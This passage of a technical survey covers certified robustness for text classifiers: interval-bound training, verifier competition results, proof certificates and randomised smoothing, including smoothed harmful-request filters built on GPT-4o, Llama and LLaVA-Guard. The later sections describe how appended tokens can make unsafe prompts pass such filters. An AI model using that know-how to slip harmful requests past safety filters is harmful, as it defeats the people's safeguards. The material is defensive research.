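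There were too many variants to enumerate, so each cell gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, followed by a lower bound. The upper bound is the accuracy against a genetic attack, and the lower bound is the share of examples proved robust with intervals.

| Data and network | Standard | Augmentation | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
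| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5% / 2.3% | 68.5% / 7.7% | 75.0% / 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% / 1.4% | 70.8% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

In every row, the proved share for certified training is higher than the attack accuracy for data augmentation, so certified training gave the more robust network however loose the bounds were. On IMDB the lead is about 30 points or more. (The abstract of the conference version by Jia and colleagues gives attack accuracies of 12% and 41% for standard training and augmentation on IMDB, instead of 8% and 35%.)

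Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words network on SNLI. The convolutional network reached only 86% on its training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help, so the robust objective seems hard to fit.

An epoch of certified training took two to four times as long as an epoch of standard training. Checking 1,000 reviews then took five seconds, while the genetic attack needed more than three hours. Jia and colleagues left out adversarial training because running such an attack at every training step would have been too slow, so their results do not show how the two methods compare.

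### Unprovable is not the same as not robust

An adversarially trained network can resist every attack and still have a verified rate near zero. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs that both receive x + 2. Its margin is

m(x) = 1 + v·ReLU(x + 2) − v·ReLU(x + 2)

The two terms cancel, so the margin is 1 for every x and every weight v. Interval arithmetic treats the ReLUs as independent, each with an output between 1 and 3, so its lower bound is 1 + v − 3v = 1 − 2v. With v = 3 the bound is −5, and with v = 0.25 it is 0.5, which proves robustness.

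Adversarial training does not favour either value of v, because it only measures the margin at particular inputs. Certified training lowers v because that raises the bound. The weights of a real network offer many choices of this kind, and only certified training favours the ones that give tight intervals.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, measured the effect on LSTMs, recurrent networks that update a state as they read each word. Their method, ARC, handles deletions and duplications as well as synonyms. If an attacker may delete one word from "to the", the state can come from "to" or from "the". ARC computes both states and continues from the smallest box that contains them, so computation grows only linearly with the length of the text. The merged box also contains states that no sentence produces, just as merging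 the intervals [1, 2] and [10, 12] gives [1, 12], which includes the values between 2 and 10.

In one test on SST sentences, an attacker could delete up to two common words such as "the" and replace up to two words with synonyms. These limits kept the number of variants small enough to check them all.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against HotFlip | Correct on every variant | Proved with intervals |
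|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 71.9% | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Augmentation | 84.0% | 77.0% | 74.4% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial | 84.0% | 78.7% | 74.6% | 4.3% |
| Certified (ARC) | 82.5% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 72.5% |

The interval rate for certified training is about 17 times that for adversarial training, but their true robustness rates differ by only 2.4 percentage points. Adversarial training has a slightly lower interval rate than standard training, although it made the network robust on almost six more sentences in every hundred.

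The gap was even wider for ASCC, which trains on the worst points it finds in the convex hull of each word's synonyms. On IMDB with up to two synonym swaps, interval bounds proved none of the ASCC network's predictions robust, while enumeration showed that 80.8% were. The corresponding figures for ARC were 71.0% and 78.2%, so the ASCC network was more robust than the ARC network despite its verified rate of zero.

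Tighter bounds prove robustness in some cases where intervals fail. On 100 SST sentences with up to three synonym swaps, Zhang and colleagues proved a standard network robust on 5% using intervals and 28% using POPQORN, the verifier for recurrent networks that La Malfa and colleagues also used. POPQORN took almost 13 minutes per sentence, compared with 0.17 seconds for ARC.

### Word deletion, where the ranking reverses

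Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness Under Text Deletion Interventions*, studied the opposite failure, a network that reacts too little to a change. Their property requires that deleting words never makes the classifier more confident in its prediction:

P(ŷ | shortened text) ≤ P(ŷ | full text)

For a fifth of the SNLI test examples, one can delete at least 78% of the words in the first sentence without lowering a standard network's confidence. Welbl and colleagues used an attention network and computed exactly how a single deletion changes the attention weights, by rescaling the remaining weights. They then extended these results to bounds for several deletions and used intervals for the later layers.

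When the first sentence had at most 12 tokens, it was also feasible to try every deletion. The table gives the share of examples that the network classified correctly and for which no deletion raised its confidence.

| Training | Proved with intervals | Every deletion checked | Beam search found no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.34% | 5.13% | 5.37% |
| Augmentation | 6.48% | 8.59% | 8.78% |
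| Adversarial, with beam search | 5.13% | 31.90% | 32.14% |
| Certified | 19.29% | 20.68% | 20.94% |

Adversarial training made networks 11 points more robust than certified training did, although its interval rate was far lower. Welbl and colleagues attribute that low rate to loose bounds. They had also tuned all the networks for the interval rate, which favours certified training, so the true lead of adversarial training could be larger with other settings.

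This result does not hold on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with longer texts. After adversarial training, the network classified 7.4% of the examples correctly without beam search finding a violation. After certified training, interval bounds proved 17.4% robust. The certified network is therefore more robust, because 17.4% is a lower bound on its robust accuracy and 7.4% is an upper bound on the other network's. But certified training lowered clean accuracy on this three-class task from 60.0% to 45.0%.

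### What a complete verifier can add

When interval bounds fail to verify a sentence, the network may misclassify a permitted variant. Alternatively, the box may contain a misclassified vector that matches no variant, or the network may be right throughout the box but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

A complete verifier can separate these cases on a small ReLU network. If it proves robustness over the whole box, the interval bounds were too loose. If it returns a counterexample, a researcher can check whether that vector belongs to a permitted sentence. If the vector does not, an integer program like that of Tomonari and colleagues can restrict the search to real words, with one more linear inequality to limit it to three swaps, and cases would remain undecided only when the solver timed out.

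The word-level networks of Huang and colleagues look small enough for a complete solver. They have 100 ReLUs for each window of five words, so a sentence of 20 words involves roughly 1,600, and the ReLUs in any window without a replaceable word have fixed modes. None of the studies in this section used a complete solver; they relied on enumeration, which becomes impractical after a few changes. On the robot questions, the complete solver Marabou proved many boxes that the incomplete verifier ERAN missed.

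The distinction matters less to someone who needs a guarantee for every input. Without a proof, the only evidence that a network is robust is the tests it has passed. For a long review with 10^31 variants, both enumeration and complete verification may be infeasible.

### Moving synonyms closer together

Certified training can also change the word vectors. The simplest change, giving all synonyms the same vector, can merge words with opposite meanings because synonym lists form chains. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

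Instead, they pass each fixed word vector through a trainable layer and draw the box around the results. Training can then find coordinates in which synonyms fit into a narrow box. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, the convolutional network never exceeded a verified rate of 52.2% on IMDB's development set. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when they switched to vectors that place synonyms close together and opposites far apart. They could then verify up to 33.2% more examples with intervals, even for networks with standard training.

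Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, train the vectors for this purpose with a triplet loss, which compares a word with one that should be near it and one that should be farther away. Their loss reduces the distances between synonyms. They report that adding it to certified training raised the verified rate on IMDB from 76.73% to 84.78%. The 84.78% rate is higher than the clean accuracy of Jia and colleagues' certified convolutional network, though the two studies may differ in their substitution lists and test texts.

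Depth remains a problem for interval bounds even with better word vectors. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and obtained no usable certificate, because the bounds grew exponentially with the number of layers.

### Character edits

Ordinary interval bounds cannot handle insertions and deletions, because these change the length of a text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) instead limit how much one edit can change the margin. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, explains that the usual limits of this kind assume numerical inputs, so text needs a different distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the number of character edits.

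Abad Rocamora and colleagues multiply one factor per layer:

G = (last-layer factor) · M(K) · M(E)

M(E) is the larger of two values, the length of the longest character vector and the greatest distance between any two character vectors, since an edit adds, removes or exchanges one vector. A convolution processes each character once at every position of its sliding window, so M(K) is the sum of the sizes of the weights for all those positions. Training divides each layer's output by its factor, which keeps G at or below 1.

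They compared this method, LipsLev, with interval bounds and with enumeration on the same networks. The table uses the version with the highest clean accuracy for each dataset. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles.

| Data | Clean accuracy | One edit: every variant checked | One edit: intervals | One edit: LipsLev | Two edits: LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
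| SST-2 | 70.0% | 48.8% | 16.1% | 14.6% | 0.7% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News | 100% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 68.7% |

On AG News, LipsLev fails to prove robustness for more than a third of the texts on which the network is robust to any single edit. Enumeration gives exact answers for one edit in about 29 seconds per text, so the main advantages of LipsLev are that it takes only about a hundredth of a second and can handle two edits. For two edits on AG News, the share of texts on which the network is robust lies between the 13.9% that LipsLev proved and the 46.5% that survived an attack.

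The loss of accuracy is severe. On SST-2 validation data, standard training reached 86% to 89% accuracy with no proofs. Limiting G to 1 reduced clean accuracy to between 63% and 67%, with proofs for 7% to 11% of the sentences. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. A penalty on G worked no better. With the strongest penalty, one version had 56.2% clean accuracy and a verified rate of 55.7%, because the network gave almost every sentence the same answer.

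### Recurrent networks in 2026

Interval bounds suit some recurrent networks much better than others. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied networks that update each number in their state by

h_t = a_t·h_(t−1) + u_t,  with a_t between 0 and 1

Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, works this way, and so does the simpler minGRU. Given the intervals for a_t and u_t, carrying the state from word to word doesn't loosen the bounds any further. In an LSTM, by contrast, the intervals can widen at every word even while the true differences shrink. Rotation can cause this. In one of their examples, each step shrinks every vector to 85% of its length but also turns it by 45 degrees, so the upright box needed to contain the result grows by 20%.

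The experiments used two-layer networks trained on IMDB reviews of up to 512 words, with up to eight substitutes per word. Networks with standard training had 86% to 91% clean accuracy. Attacks reduced this to about 50%, and interval bounds verified none of the predictions as robust, so the networks' true accuracy under worst-case substitutions could be anywhere from zero to about 50%.

With certified training, minGRU reached 83.7% clean accuracy. Interval bounds proved about 75% of the reviews robust to synonym swaps with no added text, and 72.2% when any number of copies of a neutral passage preceded the review, with swaps allowed in the copies too. Mamba did worse under the same training, with two of its three runs falling below 78% clean accuracy.

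The training schedule had a large effect on accuracy. In an earlier round with a different schedule, networks with certified training reached only 62% to 68%. Some of the accuracy lost in older studies may therefore be due to poor optimisation rather than to robustness itself.

For minGRU, the remaining loss in clean accuracy is a few points compared with similar networks, and somewhat more compared with the BERT and BiLSTM classifiers of Yang and colleagues, which exceeded 91% on IMDB. Clean accuracy doesn't measure the loss of long-term memory. To obtain proofs for any length of preceding text, Xie and Alanwar limited how long the network's state could retain information. After 4,096 words of neutral text, the certified networks retained no detectable trace of the review, while minGRU networks trained without the limit still retained one in two of three runs.

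## How far the verifiers agree and whether their answers can be checked

A verified rate depends on the verifier as well as the network. Casadio and colleagues ran four verifiers on the same medical classifier, adversarially trained on sentence-level boxes, and got verified rates from 29% to 88%.

| Verifier | Type | Regions | Verified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | complete | boxes | 88.41% |
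| Marabou | complete | boxes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | incomplete | boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | incomplete | zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | incomplete | boxes | 29.10% |

The lower three rates are unsurprising because ERAN and CORA are incomplete, and CORA's two rates concern different regions. But α,β-CROWN and Marabou are both complete for ReLU networks, so they must agree on every box if both finish and neither makes an error. Their rates differ by about six percentage points, or roughly 61 of the 989 medical boxes. The published tables list only proofs, so they do not show what Marabou returned for those 61. The best evidence comes from the annual competition, which has run both tools on very similar networks.

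### The competition and its text benchmark

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chooses a machine with or without a graphics card. The time limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours. One wrong verdict cancels the points from fifteen correct ones. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100 and the others get a proportional share, which gives all benchmarks equal weight. When two tools disagree, the one that reported a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers run the network on it.

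SafeNLP became a competition benchmark in 2024. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes two adversarially trained networks, one for robot questions and one for medical queries. The benchmark contains 1,080 randomly selected boxes around positive sentences and their rewordings. For each box, a tool has 20 seconds to determine whether the network classifies every point as positive. The table combines the 2024 results with those that Ladner and colleagues report for 2026. A penalty means either a wrong verdict or a reported counterexample that was missing or invalid.

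| Tool | 2024: proved | 2024: refuted | 2024: penalties | 2026: proved | 2026: refuted | 2026: penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 421 | 659 | 0 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 277 | 586 | 0 | 387 | 660 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | – | 390 | 573 | 86 |
| nnenum | 321 | 642 | 1 | 262 | 579 | 54 |
| Bright | – | – | – | 278 | 659 | 0 |
| NNV | 166 | 165 | 0 | 254 | 645 | 0 |
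| CORA | 266 | 269 | 0 | 258 | 639 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | – | 161 | 662 | 0 |
| n2v | – | – | – | 161 | 644 | 0 |
| ACT | – | – | – | 139 | 585 | 0 |
| NeVer2 | 161 | 466 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Marabou | 300 | 375 | 402 | – | – | – |
| SobolBox | – | – | – | 0 | 203 | 0 |
| Agate | – | – | – | 162 | 0 | 661 |

The leading tools can answer every query in the benchmark. α,β-CROWN did so in the benchmark's first year and again in 2026, when Vibecheck did too. The benchmark still distinguishes among the other tools. SuperSimple, whose developer built it partly to detect benchmarks that have become too easy, solved 76%. Its quick gradient search found all 662 counterexamples, but its bounds verified only 161 of the 418 robust boxes, so the difficulty on these networks is almost entirely in proving robustness.

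The 2026 results also include the exact share of robust boxes, which is 418 of 1,080, or 38.7%. The other 61.3% each contain a vector that the network misclassifies, although that vector may not correspond to any sentence. Most failures to prove robustness on this benchmark are therefore failures of the network rather than the verifier, even after adversarial training.

The totals for the two years differ by three boxes, which a new random selection would easily explain. If the queries were the same, either three of the 2024 proofs were wrong or the two editions treated borderline cases differently.

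### Timeouts, settings or tolerance

Timeouts alone could explain the gap between α,β-CROWN and Marabou on the medical boxes. In the study by Isac and colleagues, Marabou left 27% of the SafeNLP queries unsolved even with 30 minutes for each, 90 times the competition's limit. Recording proofs put Marabou at a disadvantage in that study, but 27% is far larger than the six-point gap on the medical boxes.

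Settings, such as whether Marabou passes the problem to the optimiser Gurobi, mainly affect how many queries finish in time. They should not change any verdict the tool reaches.

Numerical tolerance affects only boxes where the lowest margin is almost exactly zero. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* provides a rough measure of how common these are, because it gives the results twice, first accepting only exact counterexamples and then also accepting those that miss by up to one millionth. The looser rule turned 51 of 6,432 proofs from six tools (less than 1%) into errors. It also overturned 382 of the 1,122 "unsatisfiable" verdicts from the seventh tool, SobolBox, but those rest on sampling and were never proofs. These figures cover many kinds of network, so the share on text classifiers could differ, but tolerance is a less likely explanation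 than timeouts.

One of the tools may also have returned an incorrect result. If Marabou returned a counterexample for a box that α,β-CROWN had reported as robust, running the network on that counterexample would show which result was correct.

Marabou reported counterexamples of this kind on SafeNLP in 2024. It received no points for 405 boxes and penalties for 402 of them. α,β-CROWN had refuted only 284 of the 405, so at least 118 penalties were for boxes that α,β-CROWN had proved robust. If those proofs are correct, Marabou must have reported counterexamples for these boxes without supplying valid ones. The remaining penalties could have the same cause or could be for false proofs.

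Brix and colleagues do not explain the penalties, but a fault in how the competition version of Marabou recorded its answers seems more likely than hundreds of reasoning errors. That version returned a verdict on 1,077 queries within 20 seconds each, many more than Marabou solved in half an hour in the later study, and 402 of its 403 penalties on the competition's main benchmarks came from SafeNLP. The penalties are therefore weak evidence about Marabou's method, but they show that a complete algorithm does not guarantee reliable output.

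### Reporting unresolved queries

If a verifier proves a share p of the boxes robust and refutes a share r, the true share of robust boxes satisfies

p ≤ true share ≤ 1 − r

The width of this interval is the share of unresolved queries. SuperSimple verified 14.9% of the SafeNLP boxes in 2026. The other 85% includes unresolved boxes as well as refuted ones, so the interval runs from 14.9% to 38.7%, and the results of the stronger tools put the true value at its upper end. SobolBox's interval runs from 0% to 81.2%, which is so wide that it gives very little information about the networks.

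Separate counts of proved, refuted and unresolved boxes would also show which comparisons between networks are reliable. If the intervals for two networks do not overlap, their ranking holds however the unresolved boxes would be decided. If Marabou left even 6% of the robot boxes undecided, the three-point difference there between training on word-level boxes and training on cubes could disappear or reverse.

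### How a proof can be wrong

The theory behind these tools assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded back to 100,000,000, so the result of a sum depends on its order:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Rounding errors in a small classifier are usually tiny, but even a tiny error can produce a false proof when the margin is close to zero. If the true lowest margin is −0.0000001 and rounding raises the computed bound to +0.0000001, the verifier wrongly reports that the classifier is robust. A tool can prevent this by allowing for the rounding error in each bound. PyRAT's developers say that their tool is sound in this respect on CPUs, but they do not claim this for GPUs.

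Rounding also makes the network that users run behave slightly differently from the one that the verifier analyses. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the network's outputs differed slightly between machines. A company faces the same problem if it verifies a filter on one system and deploys it on another, or stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. In a text filter, rounding in the encoder can also move a sentence's embedding across the edge of a verified box.

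A tolerance can make two contradictory answers count as correct. If the lowest margin in a box is +0.0000001, a proof of robustness is right, but a competition that allows an error of one millionth would also accept the point with that margin as a counterexample. In 2026, the organisers therefore required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region. If its output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the reference software rounds.

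Software bugs can cause more serious errors than rounding. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team found that the competition version of Marabou gave unsound results on image transformers. Marabou computed bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed where counterexamples were expected. That case involved softmax functions and products, which the SafeNLP networks do not contain.

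Other errors concern only the output. NeuralSAT and CORA lost points in 2024 because they wrote correct answers in an unexpected format, and correcting the format moved NeuralSAT from last place to second. In 2026, a late bug in Agate made its counterexamples invalid, which explains its 661 penalties on SafeNLP. NeuralSAT's 86 penalties that year are harder to interpret because the published count does not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples. At least 58 of them fell on boxes with a real counterexample, since NeuralSAT failed to prove only 28 of the robust boxes.

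The scoring can detect a false proof only if someone knows a counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 queries about image transformers, ACT proved every property in 2026, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. Two other benchmarks avoid this problem. One consists of networks translated from logical formulas with known answers, and the other contains counterexamples hidden where ordinary searches rarely find them.

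Independent checks become more valuable as AI writes more software. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It came second overall in 2026 with no penalties on the main benchmarks, but this result does not prove that its code is correct.

### Certificates for "unsatisfiable"

Unlike a counterexample, a bare "unsatisfiable" gives a user nothing to check. In its proof-production mode, Marabou adds a certificate based on Farkas' lemma. This theorem says that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when someone can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement. Take

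x − 2y ≤ 1

−3x + 6y ≤ −6

Multiplying the first inequality by 3 gives 3x − 6y ≤ 3. Adding the second gives 0 ≤ −3, so no x and y satisfy both. The certificate consists of the multipliers 3 and 1, which can be checked with this short calculation even if finding them took a long search.

A network with ReLUs also needs case splits, so Wu and colleagues organise the certificate as a tree. Each branch fixes the mode of a ReLU, and each leaf contains the multipliers that rule out its case. The earlier network with two ReLUs needs only one split. A counterexample would have to satisfy 0.25 + f₁ − f₂ ≤ 0, where f₁ and f₂ are the ReLU outputs.

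- If the second ReLU is inactive, f₂ ≤ 0. The first ReLU's output is never negative, so −f₁ ≤ 0. Adding all three inequalities gives 0.25 ≤ 0.
- If the second ReLU is active, f₂ = x − 0.2, which implies f₂ − x + 0.2 ≤ 0. A ReLU's output is never below its input, so x − f₁ ≤ 0. Adding these to the first inequality gives 0.45 ≤ 0.

All the multipliers are 1. The checker confirms that the two branches cover both modes and that each sum is impossible. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou chose the split or computed its bounds. In larger proofs, a node may also contain lemmas, which are tighter bounds that Marabou derived from a ReLU. Each lemma needs its own multipliers.

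Small rounding errors in the multipliers do not necessarily invalidate a certificate. If the terms in x cancel except for a remainder of 0.000001·x, and x lies between −1 and 1, the remainder can change the sum by at most 0.000001. That is too little to remove a contradiction such as 0.45 ≤ 0. A checker that calculates with exact fractions can account for the remainder and reject a proof only when the error is large enough to remove the contradiction.

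The certificates can become large. A SafeNLP network has about 258 linear equations in Marabou's encoding: 128 for the inputs of the ReLUs, 128 for the differences between their outputs and inputs, and two for the scores. With one multiplier per equation at each end point, a proof with 10,000 end points could contain about 2.6 million numbers, not counting any lemmas.

In 2024, the proof-production mode also could not run in parallel. Isac and colleagues' SafeNLP results do not measure the overhead of recording proofs. Measuring it would require running the same configuration with and without proof recording.

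The checker may also contain errors. Marabou's built-in checker is much simpler than the solver, but it is part of the same program. In 2024, Wu and colleagues wrote that a separate checker, with precise arithmetic and a formal proof of its own correctness, was still being developed. Research on certificates has since spread beyond Marabou, including published work by NeuralSAT's developers on generating and checking proofs. But the competition still accepts an answer of "unsatisfiable" without a certificate, and in 2026 its organisers described mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

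## What can be guaranteed for classifiers the size of language models

None of the exact tools can verify a full transformer, because no linear program can express its attention layers. For classifiers the size of language models, researchers offer weaker guarantees. Some hold only for a modified version of the classifier and fail with a small, known probability. Others are exact but cover only a small part of the system, or a model's answers to a single prompt.

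### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from any existing one. The new classifier makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the original classifier on each, and returns the most common label. An attacker who changes a few words also changes the random copies, but we can calculate how far this can shift the vote. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) introduced the method for synonym substitution and applied it to BERT.

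Each word has a synonym list, which contains the words an attacker may substitute for it, and a perturbation list, which is usually longer and contains up to 100 related words. The word used in each random copy is chosen from the perturbation list with equal probability.

Suppose an attacker may change "this movie is good" to "this film is great". The perturbation lists of "movie" and "film" contain 100 words each and share 95, and those of "good" and "great" share 90. A random copy of the original then uses shared words in both positions with probability

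0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

The attacked sentence produces each of these copies exactly as often as the original does, so the two votes can differ only because of the other 14.5% of copies. If a copy of the original is labelled "positive" with probability p, a copy of the attacked sentence is labelled "positive" with probability at least p − 0.145. The majority label therefore stays "positive" as long as p is above 0.645.

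In general, if the attacker may change R words,

|p(X′) − p(X)| ≤ 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R

where X is the original text and X′ the attacked one. Each q is the smallest share of a word's perturbation list that also appears in the list of one of its synonyms, and the product uses the R words with the smallest shares. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound exists for someone who knows only the vote on the original text.

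Even this short sentence can have 100 million copies, so p has to be estimated from a sample. With n copies and two classes, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, shows that the observed share exceeds p by at most

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

except with probability δ. For 5,000 copies and δ = 0.01, this is 0.023. If 3,500 of the 5,000 copies come out "positive", p is at least 0.700 − 0.023 = 0.677. The share for the attacked sentence is then at least 0.677 − 0.145 = 0.532, which is still a majority, so the method certifies the label. With 3,300 positive copies the same calculation gives 0.492, and the method can't certify the label even though it may be stable.

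The guarantee covers only the vote, so BERT may still misclassify "this film is great" when run on the sentence just once. To get the guarantee, a company has to run the vote on every message, with enough copies. If the true share for the attacked sentence is 0.532, a vote of 5,000 copies will almost always give the right label, but a vote of 100 will fail to about one time in four. The 1% chance of error also applies to each text separately, so on average up to 12 of the certificates for the 1,250 film reviews in the main test could be false.

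Those reviews came from IMDB, and the attacker could replace every word at once. Smoothed BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35%, the share of reviews it classified correctly and with a certificate. Ordinary BERT had 91% accuracy, which an attack reduced to 20.1%. For a convolutional network, smoothing certified 81.16%, slightly more than the 79.74% and 78.74% certified by two methods based on interval bounds. On Amazon reviews with five classes, smoothing certified only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for the better interval method.

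A certificate can hold even when every word is changed, although a product of 200 factors of 0.99 is only 0.13, because the perturbation lists come from chains of synonyms. If a chain contains at most 100 words, all its members have the same list, so swapping them doesn't affect the vote. The weakness of this design is that such chains can connect opposites, as Jia and colleagues found when "good" and "bad" ended up in one group.

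Longer lists make the vote more stable but make the copies harder to classify. With 20 words per list, the convolutional network had 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. With 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with 1,000 they fell to 67.5% and 65.1%.

### Certificates for arbitrary edits

Other versions of smoothing need no synonym list because they hide words instead of replacing them. Suppose each copy masks every word independently with probability β, and the attacker has changed d words. With probability β^d, a copy masks all the changed words, and the copies of the two texts are then identical. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive the resulting bound:

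p(X′) ≥ p(X) − (1 − β^d)

The certified radius is the largest d for which the right-hand side stays above one half. Masking half the words certifies nothing, because even a unanimous vote could fall to exactly one half after one change. Masking 90% of the words allows a radius of at most six, since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. A useful radius therefore requires a classifier that recognises the class from a small fraction of the words.

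*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest recent results on ordinary text classification. It fine-tunes RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, on texts with most of their words randomly deleted. If a shortened copy of the attacked text contains none of the inserted or replaced words, the same copy could have come from the original, so the certificate covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. The method deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts. An attacker can change this share by adding words, so the program checks every combination of edits up to the radius.

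The table shows AdaptDel+, the version with tuned deletion rates. It used 1,000 copies of each text to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it, with a 5% chance of error per text. Misclassified texts count as zero in the mean radius.

| Data | Average length | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Mean certified radius | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five star ratings | 134 words | 69.3% | 56.2% | 0.8 words | 2.5 s |
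| IMDB, film reviews | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.1% | 2.8 words | 1.8 s |
| SpamAssassin, emails | 228 words | 98.0% | 96.9% | 12.4 words | 1.9 s |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 words | 99.2% | 95.1% | 10.7 words | 2.2 s |

(The paper's main results table labels the IMDB figures as SpamAssassin and the SpamAssassin figures as Yelp, but a second table shows which is which.)

Spam emails are repetitive enough that a few words left after deletion can identify them, so the filter loses only about one point of accuracy and tolerates 12 edits. Star ratings depend on finer distinctions, and the method cannot certify the median Yelp review against even one edit. The method is nearly useless for short questions. For example, deleting each word of "Are you a robot?" with probability 0.9 leaves an empty text two times in three.

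Edit distance is also a poor measure of meaning, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A radius of one includes inserting "not", which hardly matters in a long email but should change the label of "this movie is good", so a large radius for a short text could be a sign of a bad classifier.

The study also compared the simpler AdaptDel method with adversarial training. On 200 IMDB reviews, a network adversarially trained with FreeLB fell from 94% accuracy to 10% under TextFooler and 6% under BERT-Attack, two attacks that substitute words. The smoothed classifier, voting over 100 copies, fell from about 86% accuracy to 48.5% and 57.5% under the same attacks. FreeLB did better against two attacks that can also insert words, with about 73% accuracy compared with 66%. Random votes make it harder for an attack to find a weakness, so these tests may overstate the smoothed classifier's robustness,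 but its certificates do not.

### Safety filters built on large models

Smoothing needs only a model's outputs, so it also works for commercial models whose weights are secret. Chen and colleagues smoothed a detector of harmful requests built on GPT-4o by replacing tokens at random, and certified an average radius of 2.02 tokens on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. With a detector built on Llama-3-8B, they allowed changes only in a reserved stretch at the end of the prompt, where many attacks add text, and the average radius was 6.41 tokens.

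Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, extended this to LLaVA-Guard, a filter that reads text and images together. They tested memes whose text and picture are harmless on their own but hateful together. With 10,000 copies per input and a 1% chance of error, the certificates covered about three tokens added to the end of the text on average, along with a small change to the image. Certified accuracy was 38% for three added tokens and an image change of size 0.5. When the attacker could replace any token, the average radius dropped to 0.33. Delattre and colleagues explain that one or two tokens are often enough to make an unsafe prompt look safe. Certifying one input took between 44 and 500 seconds on an H100 GPU.

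These certificates cover a smoothed filter that raises an alarm if the base model flags more than 0.0046% of the copies, rather than a majority. Delattre and colleagues took this threshold from Chen and colleagues. It makes large radii much easier to certify, because an attacker has to get almost every copy past the base model. When Delattre and colleagues attacked the filter within the certified limits, the certificates held, but the base model appears to have labelled about 74% of the copies "safe", so a majority vote would typically have let such inputs through.

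The low threshold is also hard to apply. An input exactly at the threshold produces 0.46 flagged copies in 10,000 on average, so about 63% of runs of that size would contain none. Many harmless inputs may also exceed the threshold, and a filter that flags nearly everything is not useful, even though it is easy to certify.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports average radii for GPT-3.5 of 1.58 words on SST-2 film-review sentences and 3.51 on AG News, using 1,000 copies and a 5% error rate. However, the proof does not seem to fit the method. The proof requires copies of the original and attacked texts to be identical whenever all the changed words are hidden, but the method fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, so the copies can still differ. The method also discards copies outside the largest cluster of similar meanings before counting votes, and the bound does not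 account for this. The reported radii should therefore not be treated as proven.

SmoothLLM, a defence for chatbots, randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate of attacks declines gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that attacks fail with at least a certain probability, estimated from two known kinds of attack. This is more realistic, but the guarantee may not cover a new attack that survives character changes more often, whereas the bounds for masking and synonym lists hold for every attack within their limits.

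### A small verified filter in front of a language model

Another approach leaves the language model unverified and places a small verified classifier in front of it. With the robot filter of Casadio and colleagues, the system would send a fixed reply, such as "I am a chatbot", to every message that the filter labels "asks about identity", and would pass only the other messages to the language model.

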